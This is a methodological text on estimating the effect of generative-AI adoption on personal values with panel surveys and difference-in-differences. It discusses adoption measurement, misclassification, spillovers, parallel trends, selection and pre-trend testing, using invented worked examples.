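Padilla and colleagues used data from the same company but counted people as adopters only if they used AI at least once in each of three consecutive weeks, and dated adoption to the first of those weeks. By the end of 2023, 2,041 of 74,940 active users, under 3%, had met this threshold. The samples differ, but the stricter threshold probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the household study's 9.3%. After adoption, people's use of search engines fell slowly, taking about 20 weeks to drop by more than 20%. If values change as gradually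 as search habits, a wave one month after adoption will be too early to detect much change.

**Donated account data** contain the conversations themselves, so researchers can date each one and see what it was about. But the history from one service can miss earlier use of another. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% of donors also used another AI service more than once a month. Many people are also unwilling to share so much data. Of 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had already donated their histories for an earlier study, only 425 agreed to share their Prolific records as well.

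A panel can combine these methods by asking everyone about their AI use and requesting account histories from a random subsample. The histories can show how often the survey answers are wrong.

### The shrinking comparison group

The share of Swiss internet users who had ever used generative AI rose from 37% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to Latzer and colleagues. The share who had never used it fell from 63% to 27%, so a study that began in 2023 with never-users as its comparison group would have lost more than half of that group within two years.

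Surveys from 2026 suggest that the share of non-users has continued to fall. *IGEM-Digimonitor*, an annual report on Swiss media use, puts the share of AI users at 80% in spring 2026, up from 40% in 2024. The survey reported by Watson found 76% of adults using AI tools, up from 62.4% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 35, the share was 90%, so a study of young adults would have at most one non-user for every nine users. Among Americans aged 14 to 29, however, use has been stable since 2025, and 19% never use AI, according to Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*.

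Researchers should be careful not to combine rates from different surveys into one trend. Bundesamt für Statistik's *In der KI-begeisterten Schweiz nimmt Desinformation zu* (2025) gives a rate of only 43% for spring 2025 because the Swiss statistical office asked about using AI to create content such as texts or images. Netzwoche's *Schweiz liegt bei KI-Nutzung über globalem Durchschnitt* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 39.1% of working-age people in Switzerland used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, about half the Digimonitor figure for that spring.

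People who still don't use AI are becoming less typical of the population. In the 2025 survey by Latzer and colleagues, 65% of non-users said AI had little to do with their daily lives, 65% worried about their personal data, and 37% were generally hesitant to try new technologies. Three-quarters did not intend to start using AI. They can still serve as a comparison group, but researchers can't assume that they resemble the non-users of early 2023, when hardly anyone had used AI.

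### When the data put people in the wrong group

Suppose 10% of the people recorded as adopters don't use AI, and 20% of those recorded as non-adopters do. Suppose also that using AI raises everyone's score for a value by 0.10 points. The average among recorded adopters rises by 0.09 points, because only 90% of them use AI. Among recorded non-adopters it rises by 0.02. The difference-in-differences is 0.07, or 70% of the true effect. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, give the general formula:

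$$\text{Estimate} = \text{true effect} \times (1 - a - b)$$

Here $a$ is the share of recorded adopters who don't use AI, and $b$ is the share of recorded non-adopters who do.

An error of 20% among recorded non-adopters is realistic for browsing records. If a third of Americans used generative AI outside work in late 2024 and the home computer records identified 16.3% as users, about a fifth of the recorded non-users were really users. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different services, and one counts people while the other counts households.

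The error also grows as AI spreads, even if people become no less honest. Suppose one in five users denies using AI, and no non-user claims to use it. When 37% of the population uses AI, these users make up about 11% of the recorded comparison group. When 73% does, they make up 35%, because there are more of them and fewer real non-users. The estimated effect falls from 89% of the true effect to 65%, so a study could wrongly conclude that AI's influence on values was weakening.

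So far the effect has been the same for everyone. If hidden users are affected more strongly than the rest, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. With $E_R$ for the average effect on correctly recorded users and $E_H$ for the effect on hidden users, the formula becomes:

$$\text{Estimate} = (1-a)E_R - bE_H$$

Suppose browsing records capture people who draft letters on a home computer but miss people who confide in a chatbot on their phones. The letter writers change by 0.02 points and the phone users by 0.20. With the same error rates as before, the estimated effect is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.20, or about −0.02. If the two recorded groups are equally large, the true average effect on users is about +0.05.

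Denteh and Kédagni simulated a similar case in which the people with the largest effects were the ones placed in the wrong group. The true effect was 3, but the estimate fell to 0.2 when 20% of people were in the wrong group and to −0.8 when 30% were. A real study is unlikely to misplace exactly the people whom AI affects most, but the example shows why researchers shouldn't assume that such errors only shrink an estimate toward zero.

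Misclassification can also undermine parallel trends, as Negi and Negi (2022) show in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*. Suppose people who hide their AI use are under unusual pressure at work, which is making achievement more important to them regardless of AI. Without AI, the importance of achievement would then rise faster among recorded non-adopters than among recorded adopters, even if actual users and non-users would have changed equally on average.

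Researchers have several ways to deal with these errors:

- **A range of error rates.** If the errors are unrelated to people's values and to how AI affects them, and $a$ and $b$ add up to at most 40%, an estimate of 0.07 means a true effect between 0.07 and about 0.12. Denteh and Kédagni recommend reporting such a range beside the ordinary estimate.
- **Two sources of data.** Denteh and Kédagni also show how to calculate limits for the effect from two sources with different error rates, such as a survey and account records, without knowing either rate. The choice of source must not be related to people's values or to whether they really use AI.
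- **A randomly varied question.** The correction by Negi and Negi handles hidden users but not false claims of use. It needs something that influences whether the data record a user correctly but affects neither her AI use nor her values. A panel could create this by giving a random half of its members a question that makes it easier to admit using AI.

### Non-adopters encounter AI too

Even perfect records would not provide a comparison group with no exposure to AI. Swissinfo's *Four out of five people in Switzerland use AI* reports that 77% of respondents in the Digimonitor survey used the AI mode in ordinary search engines. Some people who read AI answers in search engines may not think of themselves as AI users, so a questionnaire should ask about this use separately.

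Non-adopters are still exposed to AI through other people's use. In a November 2024 survey of 647 Americans, 45.7% had used generative AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to somebody else (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025). Some recipients had presumably never opened a chatbot. Non-adopters also work with colleagues who use AI and read articles that AI helped to write.

People who don't use AI themselves can still be affected by its use around them. The average effect therefore compares an adopter's values with what they would have been if she had not used AI while others still did, not with what they would have been in a world without AI. Suppose AI-written text and AI search results lower the importance of tradition by 0.08 points for everyone, and personal use lowers it by another 0.05. Adopters' scores fall by 0.13 and non-adopters' by 0.08, so the difference-in-differences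 estimate is −0.05. This correctly measures the added effect of personal use but leaves out the larger 0.08-point decline that both groups share.

Indirect contact could also produce an apparent effect where personal use has none. If non-adopters resent receiving messages written by AI and start to care more about independence, adopters will seem to have come to value it less, even if their own values haven't changed.

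Researchers can ask non-adopters how often their colleagues, relatives and friends use AI, then check whether the values of those with more contact change more. This might reveal an indirect effect, but people with many AI users around them differ from others in age and occupation, so the comparison has the same weaknesses as comparing users with non-users. Comparing everyone's values with the trend before 2022 would capture the shared shift, but it couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of inflation, war or the end of the pandemic.

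### People who stop using AI

Many difference-in-differences methods treat adoption as permanent, but people can stop using AI for months and start again, so researchers must decide whether to count former users as adopters. If they count everyone who ever passed the threshold, they measure the effect of starting, including whatever happens after people stop. Suppose AI shifts values by 0.10 standard deviations during use, but a quarter of adopters have stopped by the later wave and returned to their old values. The average effect is then 0.075 standard deviations, which correctly measures the effect of starting but understates the effect on people who continue.

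Counting only current users as adopters can bias the results. Someone might stop using AI because she dislikes how it has changed her priorities. If researchers exclude her or move her to the comparison group, they lose evidence of the effect they are looking for. It is safer to keep her among the adopters in the main analysis and also report results for current and former users separately.

The data may also wrongly show that someone has stopped using AI. Blank and colleagues counted households as adopters even if they didn't keep visiting ChatGPT, because people may switch to another service or to a phone app. The adoption-history module should therefore cover all AI services and devices. Statistical methods can handle treatments that people start, stop or use in varying amounts, but they need this history for non-users as well as users.

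## The basic comparison and the assumption of parallel trends

Once researchers know who adopted AI and when, they can calculate the difference-in-differences from four averages. Deciding whether the result is the effect of AI is harder, because that depends on how adopters' values would have changed without AI.

### Why fixed differences cancel

Suppose a panel has two waves and nobody uses AI at the first. Non-adopters then give two scores without AI, $Y_{i1}(0)$ and $Y_{i2}(0)$. Adopters give $Y_{i1}(0)$ at the first wave, as long as their coming adoption has not already affected them, and $Y_{i2}(1)$ at the second. The difference-in-differences (DiD) is therefore

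$$\text{DiD} = E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

Now add the adopters' missing score, $Y_{i2}(0)$, and subtract it again. The total stays the same, but it splits into two parts:

$$\text{DiD} = \underbrace{E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 1]}_{\text{average effect on adopters}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]}_{\text{gap in untreated trends}}$$

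The gap in untreated trends is how much more adopters' values would have changed than non-adopters' if nobody had adopted AI. Parallel trends is the assumption that this gap is zero.

A simple model of scores without AI shows which differences between people matter:

$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a person's lasting level, $\lambda_t$ is a shift that everyone shares at wave $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. Subtracting a person's first score from their second removes $\alpha_i$, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes $\lambda_t$. In the invented self-enhancement example, adopters started 0.40 points above non-adopters. If that gap is lasting, it doesn't bias the estimate, whatever its size, because the estimate compares only changes.

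Age can produce such a difference. Suppose that in the same example the scores of people under 35 would have fallen by 0.10 without AI, while older people's would not have moved:

| | Share under 35 | Change without AI | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 70% | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Non-adopters | 20% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Difference | | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Adopters' scores fell by 0.04 but would have fallen by 0.07 without AI, so the effect of AI is −0.04 − (−0.07) = +0.03. The ordinary estimate of −0.02 has the wrong sign. In this example, a fall of 0.10 is an eighth of a standard deviation, about as much as the fastest-changing young adults in the Dutch panel would change in two years.

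The gap between groups whose trends are not parallel usually grows with time. Arkhangelsky and Imbens think trends are unlikely to stay parallel over a long period for many people, and they treat the assumption as an approximation. If two groups would drift apart by 0.02 points a year without AI, the bias is 0.04 after two years and 0.10 after five. This gives researchers a reason to keep the last baseline and the first follow-up wave close together, even though a slow effect of AI needs time to appear.

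### When people choose to adopt

Parallel trends can hold even though people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out which reasons for adopting are compatible with the assumption. Suppose researchers know which factors people base the decision on, such as their age or recent mood, but not how they weigh them. Parallel trends is then guaranteed only if those factors do not predict how the outcome would change without the chatbot.

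If people's decisions to adopt AI could depend on anything, parallel trends would be guaranteed only if everybody's scores would have changed by exactly the same amount without AI. People's scores rise and fall by different amounts from wave to wave, so anyone who relies on parallel trends is assuming something about why people adopted AI.

| What people act on | When parallel trends holds | How it could fail with AI |
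|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits | The traits don't predict later change | Young people adopt more often, and their values change faster |
| A passing state before adoption | The state lasts, or is missing from the baseline | People adopt in an unusually ambitious month, and the ambition then subsides |
| The effect they expect from AI | People who expect a large effect would otherwise have changed as much as others | People in fast-changing jobs expect to gain most, and those jobs also change their values |
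| A coming change in their lives | The change would not affect their values | Someone learns to use AI for a new job that would have changed her values anyway |

**Passing states** can bias the comparison through regression to the mean. Economists found this problem in studies of job training, where people often enrolled after a temporary fall in earnings. Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* that their earnings would have recovered on average even without the training, so a difference-in-differences would attribute the recovery to the training. In a study of values, the bias could go the other way. If people take up AI when they feel unusually ambitious, their ambition will subside afterwards, and AI will seem to have made them less ambitious.

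Ghanem and colleagues give a formula for the bias when people act on what has happened to them so far. It assumes that a person's distance from the average fades at one rate, whatever caused it:

$$\text{Bias} = (\rho - 1) \times \text{baseline gap} + \text{difference in later shocks}$$

The persistence $\rho$ is the share of a first-wave difference that should remain at the second wave. The last term covers later events that affect adopters and non-adopters differently, and it is zero if adoption is unrelated to those events. With a baseline gap of 0.40 and a persistence of 0.7, the bias is −0.12, six times the estimate of −0.02.

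For values this is probably too pessimistic. If people have settled dispositions, the lasting differences between them remain, and only the temporary part of the gap disappears. Much of the fluctuation in scores also comes from careless or random answering, which cannot lead anyone to open a ChatGPT account. But even if the temporary part makes up only a tenth of the 0.40 gap, the bias is −0.04, still twice the estimate.

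The timing of the baseline determines the direction of this bias. If the first wave falls in people's ambitious month, the estimate will be too low. If the first wave comes before that month and the second falls within it, the estimate will be too high, because it will include a rise in ambition that began before people adopted AI.

Data from a job-training programme show how large the bias can be. Ghanem and colleagues compared 185 trainees in an American programme of the 1970s with 15,992 people outside it. A difference-in-differences estimate put the effect on yearly earnings at $3,621, but a randomized experiment with the same trainees had found $1,794, so the bias was $1,827. Before the programme, the trainees had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. For that gap, the formula gives a bias of about $1,600 to $4,800, depending on the persistence and the later shocks. It gets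 the direction right but leaves the size very uncertain.

Parallel trends can hold even if people adopt AI because they expect it to help them, provided that those who expect the most benefit would otherwise have changed like everybody else. Few people are likely to take up a chatbot to change their values. They are more likely to have a practical reason, which threatens the assumption if it also changes their values. A new job, a degree course or a divorce could lead someone to use AI and also change what she cares about.

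Ghanem and colleagues recommend that researchers establish who made the decision, when, and what that person knew at the time. In a panel study, researchers can do this by asking adopters why they started and whether anything important had changed in their work or family in the preceding months. They should ask non-adopters about the same events over the same period so that they can compare the two groups.

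### What people's values looked like when they chose a new setting

In the three studies by Bardi and colleagues, people's values already fitted their new lives early on, which gives some idea of the kind of selection to expect.

Researchers questioned 81 police recruits in England in their second week of training, and 39 of them again nine months later. Compared with 912 Britons of the same ages, the recruits already gave more weight to conformity and power and less to self-direction, as one would expect of people who want to enforce the law. None of the ten values measured changed significantly during training. Conformity fell slightly and power did not change, so there was no sign that recruits' values were becoming more typical of police. However, with 39 people the study could reliably detect only changes of medium size or larger.

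**Students.** The second study comes closest to a difference-in-differences, because it followed two groups over the same period. At the start of each of their three years at university, 131 psychology students and 65 business students rated their values on a scale from −1 to 7. The researchers also surveyed 107 prospective students, who were different people, eight to eleven months before their courses began. The table shows psychology students' centred scores minus business students':

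| Value | Before the course (prospective students) | Start of first year | Start of third year | Change during the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.35 | +0.46 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| Universalism | +0.52 | +0.51 | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Power | −1.29 | −1.19 | −1.09 | +0.10 |

The last column, the difference-in-differences, estimates how differently the two courses affected their students. If the courses had taught students the values of their future professions, the first two gaps would have widened and the third would have become more negative. Only benevolence moved that way, and taken together the changes were not significant. A researcher who had surveyed only third-year students might have concluded that business courses make people care more about power, although nearly all of the gap in power existed before teaching began.

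The gaps also help show whether students chose their course because of a passing state or lasting values. Individual students' scores on these three values correlated at only 0.44 to 0.60 between the first and third years. If students had chosen based on how they felt at the time, the gaps should have shrunk to about half their size. The power gap kept 92% of its size and the benevolence gap grew, though the universalism gap fell to 63%. This suggests that people choose mainly based on lasting values, which is the harmless case for difference-in-differences. The evidence is not conclusive, because the courses themselves may have maintained the gaps.

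Bardi and colleagues found that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more since their first, but the researchers could not tell whether the career plan or the value change came first. The same could happen with AI if people who are becoming more ambitious take it up as part of that change. This kind of selection is more awkward to deal with.

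**Polish migrants to Britain.** The third study recruited 418 people within three months of their arrival. It analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered again nine and eighteen months later. On arrival, they already gave less weight to conformity, tradition and security than people of similar ages in Poland, and more to stimulation and self-direction. Eight values differed between Britain and Poland, but only two of them changed significantly among the migrants:

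| Value (centred score) | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

Bardi and colleagues conclude that the migrants' values as a whole moved towards British ones, because the overall difference from people in Britain roughly halved. The pattern is less clear for the two values in the table. Self-direction moved past the British level. Power started below the level in both countries and then rose, which could reflect adaptation to Britain or recovery from a temporary low around the move. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without a group of Poles who stayed at home and answered the same three surveys.

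All three studies lost many participants. Those who stayed had similar initial values to those who left, but the two groups' values may still have changed differently. For a study of AI, the main lesson is that large gaps in values at baseline are normal and by themselves provide little evidence about whether trends are parallel.

### Comparing people with similar characteristics

If age explains why trends differ, researchers can compare adopters and non-adopters of the same age. This replaces the original assumption with conditional parallel trends: without AI, adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters with the same characteristics. In the running example, assume that AI raises everyone's score by 0.03:

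| | Change among adopters | Change among non-adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 35 and over | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

Averaging the two differences, weighted by the adopters' age mix (70% and 30%), gives +0.03, the correct answer. A regression must include year of birth as a predictor of the change in score. Including it only as a predictor of the score is not enough, because year of birth is part of a person's lasting level, which the subtraction has already removed.

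Adjustment requires non-adopters comparable to each relevant kind of adopter. Young non-adopters are already scarce, and even fewer match the adopters in sex, education and occupation. Researchers also have to use characteristics from before adoption, because AI use may lead to a different job, and comparing only people with the same later job would then remove part of the effect.

In the job-training data, adjusting for age, education, marital status and ethnicity lowered the estimate from $3,621 to $2,436, which removed about two-thirds of the bias. Ghanem and colleagues found that the adjustment also halved the gap in earnings before the programme. By their formula, a smaller baseline gap reduces the bias that regression to the mean can cause. A values panel should therefore report how far adopters and non-adopters still differ at baseline after adjustment, even though a constant difference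 would cancel out when the two groups' changes are compared.

**Doubly robust estimation** combines two ways of adjusting. One is to predict each person's change without AI from the changes of similar non-adopters. The other is to weight non-adopters so that they resemble adopters. In the example, each non-adopter under 35 would count 3.5 times, because 70% is 3.5 times 20%, and each older one 0.375 times. The combined estimate is

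$$\overline{(\Delta Y - m(X))}_{\text{adopters}} - \overline{(\Delta Y - m(X))}_{\text{weighted non-adopters}}$$

where $\Delta Y$ is a person's change, $X$ their characteristics, and $m(X)$ the predicted change without AI. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose researchers wrongly predict that everybody would have changed by −0.05. Adopters then exceed the prediction by 0.01 on average. With the correct weights, non-adopters changed by −0.07, so they fall short of it by 0.02. The difference is still +0.03. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, the result is also +0.03.

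The word "robust" can mislead, because the method only protects against using a measured characteristic in the wrong way. If adopters were more likely to have just changed jobs and the panel survey didn't record this, neither part of the method accounts for it.

### Adjusting for earlier values

It seems natural to treat people's earlier values as one more characteristic and compare adopters with non-adopters who had the same score at the baseline. In a regression, researchers would subtract only a fraction $\theta$ of the baseline gap, where $\theta$ is how strongly the first score predicts the second within each group:

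$$\text{Adjusted estimate} = \text{gap at wave 2} - \theta \times \text{gap at wave 1}$$

Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole gap, so the two methods agree only if $\theta = 1$ or there was no gap to begin with. In the original example the gap was 0.40 at the first wave and 0.38 at the second. With $\theta = 0.7$, the adjusted estimate is 0.38 − 0.28 = +0.10, while the difference-in-differences is −0.02. Which is closer to the truth depends on why people adopted:

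- **They acted on their lasting values.** The gap would have stayed at 0.40 without AI, so −0.02 is right. Adjustment adds a false effect of 0.12, because adopters and non-adopters with the same first score regress towards different averages.
- **They acted only on the state that the first score recorded.** The gap would have shrunk to 0.28 without AI, so +0.10 is right. Difference-in-differences is too low by 0.12 because it mistakes regression to the mean for an effect.

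The true effect can lie outside the range between the two results. Zhang considers people who act on both their lasting level and their latest score. For example, generally ambitious people might take up AI when their ambition is temporarily low. Their ambition would have recovered anyway, so difference-in-differences would overstate the effect. Matching on the latest score doesn't help, because it pairs an adopter whose score is temporarily low with a non-adopter whose score is normally low, and only the adopter's score would recover. In Zhang's simulation of such a case, both ordinary difference-in-differences and a doubly robust version that adjusted for the latest score were biased.

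Arkhangelsky and Imbens point out that a regression that includes both a constant for each person and their previous score is biased when a panel has only a few waves. The regression estimates each person's constant from those same waves, so a chance error in one score affects both that estimate and the previous score.

Longer histories are more useful, and Zhang proposes using many waves before adoption to find people with similar lasting traits. To compare two people, the method takes the difference between their scores at each earlier wave, multiplies it by the difference between two other people's scores at that wave, and averages the products across waves. It repeats this with many other pairs and keeps the largest average. Unrelated fluctuations tend to cancel in the averages, and lasting differences remain. Researchers can then match each adopter with non-adopters who have a similar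 history and a similar latest score.

This method needs far more waves than most value panels have. The German GESIS panel, with nine yearly rounds before ChatGPT's launch, is one of the few where it could be tried. The method also assumes that no unmeasured event after the baseline affects both adoption and values, so it would not solve the problem of a new job that affects both.

For most panels, ordinary difference-in-differences seems the better main estimate, because the evidence suggests that people's values are fairly settled and that whether they adopt AI is related to the lasting level of those values. Researchers can report the adjusted estimate beside it. If the two differ as much as −0.02 and +0.10, the conclusion depends on an assumption about why people adopted AI, and readers should know that. Averaging several earlier waves also helps, because it reduces the effect of one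 unusual month on the baseline.

### Building a comparison group

Economists developed synthetic control mainly to study countries and regions. Researchers look for a weighted mixture of comparison groups that matched the adopters' path before adoption, then use the same mixture to estimate the path adopters would have followed without AI. This replaces the assumption that adopters would have followed the average comparison group.

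Suppose that everybody in one occupation starts using AI after the second wave, and that two other occupations don't:

| Average self-enhancement | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 (after adoption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting occupation | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.51 |
| Occupation A | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Occupation B | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Mixture of 75% A and 25% B | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.48 |

The mixture matches the adopting occupation at both earlier waves and then falls to 3.48, so the estimated effect is +0.03. A difference-in-differences estimate between waves 2 and 3 that weighted A and B equally would be +0.01, because B's values never change and the adopters' values were already falling.

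*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (Sun, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines the two methods for surveys with few waves. The estimate is valid if either parallel trends holds or a fixed mixture of comparison groups would have kept matching the adopters had they not adopted AI. Researchers don't need to know which assumption holds, but the estimate is invalid if both fail. The method requires at least as many waves as comparison groups, so a panel with four waves could use up to four occupations or regions as comparisons. Each group must also contain many people.

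The main obstacle is that the whole group has to adopt at once. This might happen when employers introduce AI, but most people who took up ChatGPT at home did so at different times. A mixture built for each adopter from two or three earlier scores would mostly match that person's random fluctuations, so the match would break down at the next wave.

### Why the scale of the scores matters

Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. Adding the same number to all scores, or multiplying them all by the same number, keeps parallel trends parallel. Other transformations, including some that are routine in research on values, can make an effect appear where there is none.

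Standardizing each wave separately can create a false effect. Suppose AI has no effect and raw trends are parallel, so the gap between adopters and non-adopters stays at 0.40 points. If the standard deviation of all scores falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.53 standard deviations, and researchers would report an effect of 0.03. They can avoid this error by dividing all waves by the standard deviation of the first.

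A centred score is a person's rating of a value minus their average rating across all values, so parallel trends in raw ratings of one value do not guarantee parallel trends in its centred scores. Suppose that without AI, ratings of achievement would fall by 0.05 in both groups, but the average rating would fall by 0.05 among adopters and stay the same among other people. Centred achievement would then stay the same among adopters and fall by 0.05 among the rest, which would look like an effect of +0.05. Trends can also be parallel in centred scores but not in raw ratings.

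If researchers count how many people score above a cut-off of 4, a fall of 0.10 in both groups will move more people below the cut-off in whichever group has more members just above it.

If AI adoption were random, trends would be parallel on all of these scales, because the two groups would start with the same mix of scores. When people choose whether to adopt AI, trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results and explain why they expect parallel trends on it.

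### Cross-lagged and latent-change models

Psychologists who study change often use other models. In a **cross-lagged** model, researchers predict later values from earlier values and earlier AI use, and predict later AI use in the same way:

$$V_{i2} = a + b\,V_{i1} + c\,U_{i1}$$
$$U_{i2} = d + e\,U_{i1} + f\,V_{i1}$$

Here $V$ is a value score and $U$ is the amount of AI use. Researchers often read $c$ as the influence of AI use on values and $f$ as the influence of values on AI use. But the first equation adjusts for earlier values, so $c$ has the same weakness as the adjusted estimate above. If users have always scored 0.40 points higher than non-users and AI has no effect, $c$ will still be about 0.12 when $b$ is 0.7. Newer versions of the model separate people's lasting levels from their fluctuations, which requires at least three waves.

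A **latent-change** model uses several questionnaire items to estimate each person's underlying change, which researchers can't observe directly. Using several items removes some of the random error. A parallel-process version models the changes in AI use and in the outcome together to test whether people who changed more on one also changed more on the other. Like difference-in-differences, it removes lasting differences between people. But the result still depends on the assumption that nothing else affected both, and the model can't show which changed first when both changed over the same months.

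*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) reports a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults that used a parallel-process model and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, from conversation and advice to programming and translation. The study measured wellbeing, so it isn't evidence about values, but it shows that results can depend on whether researchers compare people at a single point in time or track how they change. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and lonelier people reported lower wellbeing. The researchers found no such link over the six months. Organizing data with ChatGPT was associated with higher wellbeing at a single point in time, while programming with it was associated with falling wellbeing over time.

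The researchers suggest that the link between advice-seeking, loneliness and wellbeing may be a short-term effect. Self-selection would explain it equally well, because lonely people may be more likely to ask ChatGPT for advice. If that difference is lasting, it would appear in a single survey but cancel out when measuring how each person changed. The lack of a link over time is also weak evidence that advice-seeking does no harm, because loneliness may change little in six months and small changes are hard to measure reliably. The programming result is also uncertain, because one of the seven uses tested could easily show a link by chance, and people who took up programming during those months may have had other reasons to feel worse, such as a harder job.

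## Testing for earlier divergence and for change before adoption

If a panel has several early waves, researchers can check whether adopters and the comparison group were already moving apart before adoption. They usually do this with an event study, in which they plot a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each wave before and after adoption.

### Building and reading the plot

Each estimate compares one wave with the same reference wave, usually the last before adoption:

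$$\hat\beta_s = (\bar{Y}_{A,s} - \bar{Y}_{A,0}) - (\bar{Y}_{N,s} - \bar{Y}_{N,0})$$

Here $A$ denotes adopters, $N$ the comparison group, 0 the reference wave and $s$ any other wave. In the following invented example, all adopters started using AI between the 2023 and 2024 waves, and the comparison group never did. The scores measure self-enhancement on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Wave | Adopters | Comparison group | Gap | Estimate |
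|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.62 | 3.21 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| 2022 | 3.59 | 3.20 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 2023 (reference) | 3.60 | 3.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| 2025 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 0.48 | +0.08 |

The estimate for 2023 is zero because it compares that wave with itself, so it isn't evidence of parallel trends. If researchers chose 2022 as the reference, every estimate would rise by 0.01 and the shape of the plot would stay the same. Because all the adopters adopted at the same time, a two-way fixed effects regression with a separate coefficient for adopters in each wave gives exactly these estimates.

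Researchers also have to show how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose each group has 3,800 people, scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and any two waves correlate at 0.7. Each estimate then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 0.014 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so for 2024 it runs from about 0.03 to 0.09.

Such an interval is too narrow for judging the whole path. If all four true values were zero, at least one of the four intervals would still exclude zero in about 16% of studies. A band that covers all four true values in 95% of studies has to extend about 2.44 standard errors on each side of the estimates. For 2024, that gives a range of 0.025 to 0.095. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined 12 economics papers with event-study plots. All 12 showed intervals for single estimates, but only one reported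 a test of all the early estimates together.

Readers usually look for early estimates near zero and a clear break at adoption. The break matters because a steady drift between the groups would not produce a break. If the gap grew by 0.02 points at every wave and AI had no effect, the plot would be a straight line through zero.

However, Roth (2024) shows that some newer methods can produce a break even when the drift is steady. They compare each later wave with the reference wave but each early wave with the one just before it. The same drift then looks like this:

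| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every wave compared with 2023 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Early waves compared with the previous wave | none | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the estimates are flat before adoption and rise afterwards, even though the only change was the drift. Readers therefore need to know which comparison the researchers plotted before they can interpret a break at adoption.

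### Why flat early estimates do not prove parallel trends

Parallel trends is an assumption about the period after adoption, but the early estimates come from before adoption. In the documentation of the did package, a program for difference-in-differences, the developers note that the assumption can hold in earlier periods and fail later, or the reverse. They still count the early estimates as one piece of evidence.

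According to *When should pre-trends be parallel?* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2026), the strength of evidence from trends before adoption depends on why people adopt. If people adopt AI because of lasting traits, and those traits don't predict how their scores will change, trends are parallel both before and after adoption. A difference in trends before adoption is then a warning that the parallel-trends assumption may also fail afterward.

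If people adopt AI in response to a recent change in their lives, the pre-adoption estimates can make a sound study look flawed. Suppose some people become more ambitious in 2022, take up AI for that reason in 2023, and keep their new level of ambition. The gap between them and non-adopters widens before adoption, but without AI it would have stayed constant afterwards. A difference-in-differences estimate that uses the last wave before adoption as its baseline is correct, but a researcher who saw the earlier widening might discard it.

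The opposite error occurs when people adopt AI in anticipation of something that will change their values, such as a new job. The estimates for the period before adoption are then flat and don't reveal the bias, because the job starts to affect people's values only when they adopt AI.

Adjusting for people's characteristics can give the same false reassurance. Suppose researchers adjust for pre-adoption income, but adopters' incomes later rise faster and higher income makes people care more about achievement. The adjusted trends can then be parallel early on and diverge later. Also adjusting for later income would solve this only if AI had not affected people's incomes.

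Ghanem and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case, because it assumes that the same process produces people's scores before and after adoption. If a pandemic or a recession changes that process, even a long run of parallel trends is weak evidence about the years that follow.

### How often the test misses a real difference

Even when a difference in trends begins before adoption, the early estimates may be too imprecise to reveal it. Roth measured this problem in 12 papers drawn from 70 with event-study plots in three leading economics journals. For each, he calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test, which checks whether any single early estimate differs significantly from zero, to detect it 80% of the time. A drift that steep would often bias the result by about as much as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes by more.

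In the worst case, a drift that the test would detect only half the time still produced a bias larger than the reported effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. These papers may not be typical, because journals may favour studies whose early estimates are insignificant, including those whose tests were too weak to find anything.

The test performs so badly because drift that often escapes detection before adoption can still produce a false effect afterward. Suppose a study has one estimate before adoption and one after, with equal standard errors, and AI has no effect. A steady drift pushes the two estimates equally far from zero in opposite directions. If the test detects the drift half the time, the later estimate will also be significant half the time, leading researchers to report an effect that doesn't exist. The bias grows with more waves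 after adoption because the drift accumulates.

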